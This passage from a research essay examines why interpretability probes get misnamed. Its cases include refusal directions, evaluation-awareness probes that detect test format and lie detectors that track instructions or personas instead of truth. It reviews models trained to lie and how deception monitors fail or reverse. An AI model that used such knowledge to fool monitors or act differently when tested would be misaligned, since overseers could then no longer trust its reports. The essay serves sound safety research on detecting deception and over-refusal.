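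These results are correlations, so the researchers also intervened. They computed the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one at the first point, and from the accepted average to the refused one at the second. Adding either direction to the activations could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, in up to 94% of cases for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. To separate the two, they added a question to each request so that harmfulness and refusal would lead to opposite replies. The question asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction turned "No" into "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal direction therefore pushes the model towards a negative reply without changing its answer about harm.

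*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports a finding that seems to conflict with this one. Its probe distinguished ordinary harmless prompts from malicious ones, but wrongly refused prompts overlapped with the malicious ones. Zhao and colleagues would expect this overlap if the probe read the activations after the formatting tokens. If it read them at the end of the request, the two findings do conflict, and the harmfulness state misfires more often than Zhao and colleagues' figures suggest.

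The cue that triggers a refusal may be ordinary phrasing rather than an alarming word. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful requests from the training data and removed only the explicitly harmful words. For example, "write a step-by-step guide to making a bomb" might become "write a step-by-step guide to making". In activation space, the harmless queries that models refused were closer to these remnants than the harmless queries they accepted were. Anyone reading the Python question would suspect the word "kill", but the model may have learned to associate refusal with phrasing that nobody would think of as dangerous.

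A refusal state may not be the kind of state that can be false. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Steve distinguishes representations of how the world is from representations of how a system would like it to be. A refusal state is closer to the second kind because it works like an order to refuse, and an order can be inappropriate but not untrue. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier work often assumed that the refusal direction encoded harmfulness. A researcher who labeled it "harmfulness" would count every wrongly refused request as a false detection of harm, and might try to teach the model what is dangerous even though, in most of these cases, the model already encodes the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

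### Entropy, and a horse that really can count

Unlike in the earlier cases, sometimes nobody studying the model has the concept needed to name a state correctly. Suppose a model monitors containers of gas, and one of its states tracks their entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what physicists can observe. A researcher who knows about temperature but not entropy sees the state rise whenever she heats a container, and names it "temperature". When she then removes a partition between two different gases at the same temperature, they mix and the state rises, but the thermometer reading doesn't change.

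The rise can be large. Mixing one mole each of two simple gases that start in equal volumes raises the entropy by 2*R* ln 2, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin, where *R* is the gas constant. To get the same rise by heating both gases at a fixed volume, she would have to take them from 27 °C to about 203 °C. So if the state means "temperature", its error is very large. She might decide instead that it has two unrelated meanings, "hot" and "partition removed".

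She could make progress without learning any more physics. If she removes a partition between two samples of the *same* gas, at the same temperature and pressure, neither the entropy nor the state will change. That rules out "partition removed" as what the state represents. After enough experiments like this, she would have a list of conditions under which the state rises. Those conditions would have something in common, even if she had no word for it.

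Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, thinks that science will increasingly face situations of this kind. Clever Hans was a horse in early-1900s Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements by its questioner. Researchers use his name for models that rely on accidental cues, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Boge describes the opposite case, in which a network trained on a vast, poorly understood dataset might succeed because it has picked up a real pattern for which no human has a concept. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem because the network would be like a horse that really could count.

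Boge credits such a network only with functional concept proxies, parts that give it some of the abilities that concepts give people but that fail in ways real concepts would not. His evidence comes mainly from physics. Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognise simulated particle collisions, then removed the information about the mass of a decayed particle by giving less weight to collisions with common mass values, until every value was equally common. In one of two simulations, the network's performance fell to chance. In the other, it did so only after they had also removed information about the angles at which particles scattered. Iten and colleagues trained a different network, with three units in its narrowest layer, to predict the motion of a pendulum. One unit came to track the pendulum's damping, another tracked the constant that sets how strongly it swings back, and the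 third was barely active.

These studies show that networks can find scientifically important quantities without anyone naming them in advance. But physicists could recognise mass and damping inside the networks because they already had those concepts. Boge worries about cases where scientists have no existing concept to compare with what the network has learned, and the evidence for such cases is necessarily less direct. His example is AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, it matched two-thirds of the test structures to within experimental accuracy. Boge quotes a protein researcher's remark that the success of AlphaFold2's predecessor had not directly improved understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

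An unfamiliar pattern could also be an accident of the data. Physicists often train networks on simulated collisions, and Boge warns that a network may learn quirks of the simulation that correspond to nothing in nature. Inside the network, such a quirk could look exactly like an undiscovered physical quantity. The best way to tell them apart is to collect data from a different source. If the state still improves the network's predictions on real collisions, it probably tracks something real. If it helps only on simulated ones, the network has learned a quirk of the simulation.

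### Several meanings, or one meaning and some mistakes?

In their dialogue, John and Steve suggested that a state that seems to have several meanings may have only one and sometimes misfire. The entropy example adds another possibility, that such a state has one meaning and never misfires.

Their suggestion is most plausible when the odd inputs resemble the supposed target, as a cow in the dark resembles a horse. The resemblance is harder to see for a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' heads and cars. Goh and colleagues considered whether it was responding to a shared feature, since a cat's eyes look a little like headlights. They used feature visualisation, which changes an image step by step to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible. This produced a complete cat's head, with whiskers, and separately the chrome and corners of a car. If the neuron detected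 cats and responded to headlights by mistake, we wouldn't expect it to respond to the rest of the car, so they concluded that it really did mean "cat or car".

Some neurons in CLIP fall between these cases. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The written words look alike, but the neuron responds to much more than the letters they share. Goh and colleagues suggest that such a neuron may date from a stage of training when the network could not yet tell the words apart. If so, it started with one meaning and some mistakes, and ended up with several meanings. They also say the overlap could be a coincidence.

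A weaker response isn't necessarily a mistake either. Another CLIP neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump. Goh and colleagues collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, and a person who couldn't see the activations sorted the images into categories. Among images that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. It also responded, less strongly, to his former vice-president Mike Pence. A researcher who sets a low threshold would count Pence as a false positive, even though the network uses this weaker response, together with other neurons, to represent him. The strength of the response therefore carries information.

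The commenters on the dialogue raise two further difficulties for any verdict. The first is that the researcher may have measured the wrong thing. If an SAE feature for cats also responds to raccoons, the model may be confusing the two animals, or the SAE may have found a direction slightly different from the one the model uses. In the second case, the model's own cat state might not respond to raccoons at all. A researcher could test this by inserting the feature's raccoon activation while the model processes a different picture and checking whether later layers respond as they do to a cat. If nothing changes, the error is probably in the SAE.

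Second, the rest of the network may correct the error. Suppose the horse state in the captioning network fires on a cow at night, and a later layer cancels the signal whenever another state detects horns. The caption is "cow". Removing the horn detector changes it to "horse", which is good evidence that the first state represented a horse and was wrong about the cow. But the two states always worked together in training, and as a pair they were right. An intervention can establish how each part contributes to the caption, but not whether the first state or the pair represents horses.

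## How can a probe fit its examples perfectly and measure something else?

Researchers found several of these states with probes, and a probe can introduce its own error. Researchers choose the probe's labels, and fitting only requires the probe to match them. If two properties agree on every example, a probe that matches the labels for one also matches the labels for the other. Adding more examples where the properties agree won't show which one the probe tracks.

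### Earlier doubts about probes

Language researchers have long used probes to ask whether a model's activations encode grammar, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe could itself learn the grammar. As a check, they trained the same kind of probe on a "control task", predicting tags that they had randomly assigned to each word in the vocabulary, so that "horse" might count as a verb in every sentence. Random tags contain no grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

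Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe identified the real part of speech 97.2% of the time and the random tag 71.2%. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The probes do about equally well on the real task, but the second is much better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes grammar.

Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they give a word like "love" the same random tag in every sentence, although it is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. This makes the task unnatural, and a probe that only memorises words does best on it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so accuracy on a control task depends on the model's activations as well as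 on the probe.

A control task also cannot detect a confounder, which is another property that correlates with the label. If every horse in the photographs stands on grass, a simple probe could detect grass in the activations instead of horses. Because it wouldn't have memorised anything, it would fail on random labels and so pass the check.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can use a correlated property, such as grass, even when the concept's own features, such as the animals' outlines, classify every example correctly. The reason is the margin, the distance between the probe's dividing line and the nearest example. When a line can separate the examples, the standard way of fitting a probe approaches the line with the largest margin if it runs for long enough.

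Suppose an image model's activations consist of two numbers, one for outline and one for grass. Most horses are at (1, 1), and a few with very clear outlines, photographed on a beach, are at (3, −1). The other animals are at the opposite points, (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that reads only the outline classifies every animal correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds outline and grass with equal weight also classifies every animal correctly, but with a margin of √2 (about 1.41), so the fitting procedure selects it. This probe also fires on a cow in a lush meadow with an outline value of −1 and a grass value of 2, because the two add up to +1. Unlike the classifier that learned to rely on grass, which had a faulty concept of a horse, this model keeps outline and grass separate, and only the probe mixes them.

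This also affects ablation. In this example, deleting the probe's direction from the activations would turn (1, 1) into (0, 0), removing the grass along with the outline. If the model then did worse at some task, the researchers could not tell which of the two it had needed. In experiments on text, Kumar and colleagues found that repeated deletion removed more of the information the model needed for its main task when that task was more correlated with the concept, and eventually left the model guessing.

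In image models, researchers call a probe's direction a concept activation vector. To measure how sensitive a model is to stripes, they take pictures of zebras and count how often a small step along the "striped" vector raises the model's output for "zebra". In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge showed that such measurements depend heavily on the few pictures that define the concept, and that even adding random noise to those pictures can change the result.

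Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, used artificial pictures to show how one concept can get a high sensitivity score because of another. Their models had to recognise striped triangles. When colour and shape were independent in the training pictures, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" scored high too. But that model recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably did not rely on redness. The vector for "red" partly encoded "triangle". In a third set, where red and triangle only occurred together, the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

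### A secret for allies and rivals

No picture in that third set could show whether a vector meant "red" or "triangle". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing" and shows how it could mislead someone trying to build a lie detector.

In Jayabahu's experiments, a language model's instructions state a secret bit, either 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and each trial has a new code for which letter means 0 and which means 1. This prevents a probe from succeeding just by learning which letter the model is about to write.

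| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on ally trials, where the model is honest, and plans to use it on rival trials. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe for the prescribed answer would therefore be fitted to the same activations and labels, and would come out identical. Testing the probe on more ally trials would not show which of the two it measures.

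On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite. Take one rival trial where the true bit is 1 and another where it is 0, and suppose the probe scores the first one higher. It has ranked the pair correctly as a truth probe and incorrectly as a prescribed-answer probe. The same goes for every such pair, and a tie counts as half a success for both labels. Since AUROC is the share of pairs that a detector ranks correctly,

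AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

If the probe scores 0.1 for truth on rival trials but 0.9 for the prescribed answer, it may be measuring the prescribed answer and have been mislabeled as a truth probe. A researcher who looked only at the first score might conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. A probe fitted on ally trials read the final layer just before the model answered. Its AUROC for truth on rival trials averaged 0.006 over three training runs, which is almost perfectly reversed. Jayabahu then fitted a second probe on ally and rival trials together, labelling each with the true bit. It scored 1.000 on the same rival trials in all three runs, so a probe could still read the true bit.

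A reversed copy of the ally-fitted probe would also have ranked the rival trials almost perfectly, but it would have got the ally trials wrong, and the mixed probe had to fit both. The mixed probe also could not have worked by combining the prescribed answer with who was asking, because the true bit matches the prescribed answer for allies and is its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of the two can follow that rule. (Linear probes failed to read "black disc" in Othello for the same reason.) The result would be stronger if Jayabahu had kept the mixed probe's scores on held-out ally trials.

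The ally-fitted probe reached 1.000 in some earlier layers, but in one training run it fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and to 0.008 at layer 27. Perhaps the later layers are preparing the answer, and a probe fitted there on ally trials mostly picks up what the model is about to say. The model always gave the prescribed answer in these runs, so the data cannot show whether the probe follows the prescribed answer or the one the model gives.

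Aliasing does not determine which label a probe will follow outside the data it was fitted to. In one run, the language model Llama-3.1-8B learned to tell every rival the same bit, whatever the truth, and so lied about half the time. The ally-fitted probe scored 0.815 for truth on rival trials. With a larger step size and batch size in training, the same model learned to lie to rivals every time, and the ally-fitted probe scored 0.056. Both versions always told allies the truth, so a researcher who had seen only ally trials could not have known that one probe would mostly work on rival trials and the other would be reversed.

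### When the labels agree most of the time

Two labels can also agree on most examples without agreeing on all of them. To build a lie detector, researchers often run a model on the same prompts twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive. They then fit a probe to tell the two apart. The label is "told to lie", but the name people want to give the probe is "lying". Jayabahu works out how often these labels agree, counting only the trials in which the second instruction calls for a lie:

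agreement = ½ [(1 − *d*_honest) + *d*_deceptive]

Each *d* is the share of trials on which the model lies under that instruction. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% of the time when told to deceive, so the agreement between instruction and behavior is ½ (0.882 + 0.688), or 78.5%. The other 21.5% of trials, where the model disobeyed, can show whether the probe detects the instruction or the lie. Gemma-2-9B always obeyed both instructions, so the agreement was 100% and no trial could separate the two labels.

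The more often the labels agree, the more trials a researcher needs to find cases where they differ. To get at least 25 such cases, she needs about 500 trials if the labels agree 95% of the time and 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time.

### Two perfect probes that disagree

To study how changing a prompt affects a model, a researcher can either fit a new probe for each prompt or reuse an old one. Jayabahu compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the model's weights fixed and using 15 versions of an instruction about how to treat rivals. One version served as the reference. Jayabahu tested the other 14 with a frozen probe, fitted once on the reference, and with probes refitted on each version's own ally trials.

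The frozen probe's AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while the refitted probes' ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Without the frozen probe's scores, a reader might conclude that some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth.

The gap was largest under the most forceful instruction, which told the model to lie to rivals on every request without exception. The refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both were right about every held-out ally trial under that instruction. Under a slightly milder version, which told the model always to lie but didn't rule out exceptions explicitly, the refitted probe scored 1.000. The activations did change with the wording, but they still contained a direction that ranked the truth correctly, the one the frozen probe used, so most of the apparent reversal came from refitting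 the probe.

Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. Jayabahu also tested frozen mixed probes from the original game on a version where the model had to work out the bit itself. On the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000. A frozen probe may score badly because the activations have moved, and a refitted probe may score badly because it follows a different property. Reporting both scores at least reveals any discrepancy that needs explaining.

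### How far the game can be trusted

The experiment's main weakness is that the model's instructions state the secret bit, so the mixed probe may be detecting a copy of those instructions that the model has carried forward rather than what the model believes.

The version in which the model has to work out the bit was meant to test this. In one example, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is therefore 0, but this isn't stated in the prompt. For a Gemma-2-9B instructed to lie to rivals, the mixed probe performed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, whereas in the original game the bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. But no model lied reliably in this version. In one Gemma run, the model lied on 54.5% of rival trials and gave allies the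 right answer on only 73.3% of theirs. The almost complete reversal of the probe on a model that always lies has therefore been shown only for bits stated in the prompt.

The mixed probe also had more training data, about 700 examples compared with about 350 for the ally-fitted probe, and Jayabahu did not compare them at equal sizes. I doubt that this explains much of the difference. Too little data should make a probe unreliable, with scores scattered around 0.5, but the ally-fitted probe was consistently reversed. More ally trials would have had the same ambiguity between truth and the prescribed answer. The rival trials in the mixed set probably mattered because their labels made it possible to distinguish the two.

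That evidence is hard to get outside a game. Fitting a mixed probe requires examples in which the model lied and the truth is known, and a developer who has never caught a model lying has no such examples.

The mixed probe's success also does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. When Jayabahu added the probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers to rivals became truthful. In a Gemma that had only been told to deceive, adding the ally-fitted probe's direction changed the answers more than adding the mixed probe's did, although the ally-fitted probe predicted the truth less accurately.

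### Does the probe detect a test, or a test's format?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. If a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, safety tests will be misleading. To look for this ability inside a model, researchers have trained probes to distinguish standard benchmark prompts from prompts that ordinary users wrote. But benchmark questions often have a rigid layout, such as four options marked A to D, and users rarely write that way, so the labels "test" and "laid out like a test" agree on almost every example.

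Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format by using four sets of prompts, one for each combination of the two. Test questions in a test format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic. User requests in a conversational format came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Another language model rewrote ShareGPT requests as benchmark questions to produce user requests in a test format. Devbunova took the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations, as test material in a conversational format.

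The table gives the share of each set that each probe classified as "evaluation". Both probes read layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, and the paired probe was trained on all four sets.

| Purpose and format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
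| Test, conversational | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request, conversational | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe looks perfect on the kinds of prompts it was trained on, but it classified almost all the rewritten user requests as evaluations and missed all the conversational test material. Prompt length does not explain this, since Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training sets. Formal language does not explain it either, because the probe almost never classified user requests as evaluations when they were rewritten in an academic tone without a test's layout. Some of the rewritten questions accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the error rate from between 55% and 70% to about 94%, so the answers had hidden part of the effect.

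This is strong evidence that "evaluation" was the wrong name for the standard probe. It is weaker evidence that the model does not represent a prompt's purpose, since the model might do so somewhere this probe did not measure.

### What did the repaired probe learn?

The paired probe's error rate of 7.2% could come from learning either a prompt's purpose or its source. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn purpose once purpose and format no longer go together. But both sets of user requests come from ShareGPT, and no test material does, so purpose and source are aliased, just as truth and the prescribed answer were. The held-out prompts were a random fifth of the same pooled data, so the error rate on them can't show which of the two the probe learned.

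The MuTual results are the best reason to suspect that the paired probe measures something other than whether a text is an evaluation. The probe classified 100% of the MuTual opening lines as evaluations. MuTual tests whether a model can reason about a whole conversation, which the opening line alone cannot test. It is hard to see what would mark such a line as part of a test, other than features typical of MuTual.

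Length could be one of those features. Devbunova matched lengths only for the standard probe's two training sets. The MuTual lines were shorter than the ShareGPT requests, and the rewritten requests were slightly longer than the real benchmark questions. So within each format, the prompts labelled "evaluation" tended to be shorter.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as an evaluation. The probes therefore aren't simply treating every prompt from outside ShareGPT as a test, because that rule would have flagged all 920. The results fit a narrower rule, that a prompt is a test if it resembles an exam question or a line from MuTual.

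It is also consistent with a probe that does detect signs of a test, if this model represents harmful requests as coming from ordinary users. But Devbunova reports that earlier probes, built by Nguyen and colleagues, consistently classified safety benchmarks as evaluations. Probes with the same name have therefore classified similar prompts in opposite ways, and at least one may be misnamed.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes for different kinds of reasoning, where each kind came from its own dataset. The paper recommends reporting a probe's accuracy at predicting both the source dataset and the intended label. If the two accuracies are equal, the probe may be detecting the source. A researcher can also remove the part of the activations that the source explains and fit a new probe on the rest, but the paper warns that this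 may also remove real information about the label. It almost certainly would in Devbunova's data, because the source completely determines the label.

A better remedy is to take prompts from each source for both labels. For example, an evaluator could put ShareGPT requests into an obvious test, and a student could ask for help with an MMLU question. A probe that recognised only the source would then be right half the time.

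### Sixteen matched pairs

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided the problem of sources by building their probe from 16 pairs of prompts, following earlier work. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as coming from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation. One version began "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other and averaged the differences over the 16 pairs. The resulting direction could not reflect a difference in topic or source, because the prompts in each pair shared both.

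They then tested the direction on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In each of six models, the AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer. This test was harder than the one used for Devbunova's paired probe, because they hadn't used either dataset to find the direction.

But confounders are a problem again at this stage, because MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a direction built from matched pairs is unlikely to depend mainly on such differences. That is a good reason to trust the direction more than the standard probe, but it does not show what separates the two collections. Many MASK prompts assign the model a role and tell it what to say, such as a shop manager who must hide the real reason for a closure. A direction that partly reflected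 "the prompt describes who is speaking to whom" could respond to these scenarios as well as to the word "evaluator".

The researchers also tried random directions, which scored close to 0.5. The average had to be near 0.5, because a direction and its exact opposite are equally likely and their AUROCs sum to one. The spread of individual scores is more informative, and Heidari and colleagues report that it was small. This shows that an arbitrary direction does not separate MASK from WildChat, but it does not rule out that a direction for formality or role-play would.

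Results from one of the six models, Nemotron3-49B, are a more direct reason for doubt. When the researchers averaged its scores over all the words in a prompt, the middle layers separated MASK from WildChat with an AUROC of about 0.3, which means that MASK prompts usually scored lower than WildChat prompts, the reverse of the expected ranking. The researchers had also set a threshold using two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and the side that indicated "evaluation" for those benchmarks indicated "ordinary use" for MASK. Heidari and colleagues describe the separation as real but say its sign depends on the benchmark. If so, "evaluation" is a poor name for the direction in those layers, since all three benchmarks are evaluations.

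At least 93.9% of each model's responses to MASK did not mention being tested. The probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted which responses did, and for four of the six models its rank correlation with these mentions was weaker than the best random direction's. Pushing the activations towards "evaluation" did make models talk about tests more. For Qwen3-8B, the average rating for such talk rose by up to about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3.

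This intervention shows that the direction can affect what a model writes. But the direction came from prompts that mention evaluators, so pushing along it might only make the topic of evaluation more prominent. A direction built from prompts about horses would probably make a model mention horses, but that wouldn't show that the model had believed a horse was present.

Sixteen pairs are also only one way of telling a model about a test. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that there are many others, and that the method has no rule for choosing among them. Different choices rank the same models differently, so one model can seem more aware of tests than another because of the wording. Averaging over many wordings can fix this, but scoring more benchmark questions does not. The paper also recommends building a direction from prompts with no relevant content and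 scoring it in the same way, a check adapted from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

No choice of prompts could produce a probe that always detects when someone is testing a model. If an evaluator copies a real user's conversation word for word into a test, the model computes the same activations in both cases, so the probe gives the same result. At best, a probe can detect signs of a test in the prompt, so "signs of a test" would be a more accurate name for it than "being tested".

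## Do truth and lie probes track truth?

Probes for truth and lying are older than probes for evaluation awareness, and they could matter more. If a model's activations showed when it was lying, a developer could catch a false answer without knowing the right one. But in the examples researchers use, truth correlates with many other properties. True statements, for example, are usually more probable than false ones, and models that lie in experiments usually do so because someone told them to.

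### Truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth inside a model without labelling anything as true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It subtracts the average activation for each ending, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. It then fits a linear probe that assigns each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", by minimising

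[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from assigning 50% to every statement. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would have this structure.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one answer. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers used whichever gave the higher accuracy.

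Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the structure is not specific to truth. A probe can fit it perfectly using any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether the question contains the letter "m". If the probe outputs *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions with an "m", and the reverse for all others, both terms are zero for every question, even though the outputs don't depend on the correct answer.

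The proof does not show that fitting would ever produce such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes were supposed to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to 50%, and many identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of an expert called Alice on each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

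### From false statements to the intent to deceive

Probes trained on labelled true and false statements can also fail to track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) examined such probes, which misclassified negated versions of their training statements, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" correctly but "Paris is not in France" incorrectly may be detecting the association between the two names rather than whether the statement is true.

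In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect the intent to deceive instead of false statements. They gave a model the same factual statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be honest and once with an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learned to tell the two cases apart from activations partway through the statement, such as after "The blue whale is the", when the text is not yet true or false. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on more realistic cases, such as a model hiding insider trading, but sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

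As with Jayabahu's lie detectors, the label records the instruction, not what the model did. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 models had answered correctly, despite the instruction, in 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive. On the 4-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 when the model had lied and 0.999 when it had answered correctly. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the state a model is in under a deceptive instruction. That state could include an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, but a probe that detected only the instruction would give the same results.

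The wording of the instructions also affects such a probe's performance more than the statements, the layer or the tokens used. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying all four. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other three for more than 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

### A conspiracy theorist on the Moon landing

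Alice's opinion appeared in the prompt, but a model can also play a character who has false beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested how lie probes respond in this case, using instructions they wrote for 15 personas. Five are from the real world, such as a flat-earther; five are from fiction, such as a Party member in Orwell's *1984*; and five are from history, such as an astronomer who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth.

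Three models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a persona and once as a helpful assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. One question was whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. A model replied as an assistant that the landing was real, but when told that it was "a staunch conspiracy theorist", it replied that the government had faked the landing. The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered truthfully as an assistant and falsely as the persona, and one researcher checked every answer by hand.

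They then tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. When each answer was paired with the instruction that had produced it, most of these probes did well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a persona instruction and every true one followed the assistant instruction, so a probe could have reached an AUROC of 1 by detecting the conspiracy theorist persona, without tracking whether the answer was true.

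To rule this out, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers under the same persona instruction, so the model processed even the true answer about the Moon as if it had given that answer while playing the conspiracy theorist. One earlier probe reads the model's activations while the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?". The probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, which means it now usually scored the false answer as more honest than the true one.

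Inserting words that the model would not have written might lower any probe's score. The researchers checked this by placing both answers under the assistant instruction instead, and the same probe scored 0.991, so the inserted text alone cannot explain the fall.

### Truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

When a model is told to play a persona, it is less likely to give the true answer than the false one. The true answer also contradicts the persona's beliefs and disobeys the instruction to play the part. Von Klinski and colleagues built separate tests for likelihood, agreement with the persona's beliefs, and obedience to the instruction. In each test, the property being tested always favors the false answer.

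For likelihood, they gave the model a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all the earlier answers are wrong. The next question is whether 11 is a prime number. "Yes" is true, but the model gives "No" a higher probability. This reversal held for all 100 pairs of answers tested.

For persona belief, the instruction describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and permits the reply to agree or disagree with her. The true answer is 42, and the false one is Nora's 13. Both answers obey the instruction, so a probe for obedience cannot distinguish them.

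The compliance rule is that the model must put its answer in square brackets. When asked for 7 + 6, it answers either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

The table gives each probe's AUROC for truth on Llama 3.3 70B and describes the earlier probes by what they learned from.

| Training examples | Own instruction | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
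|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or not | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
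| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes and no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Repaired probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on compliance, most of them far below. A score of 0.032 means the probe rated a wrong answer in the right brackets as more honest than a right answer in the wrong brackets about 97% of the time. The exception scored 0.956, but it is hardly a success because it ranked the Nora answers exactly backwards.

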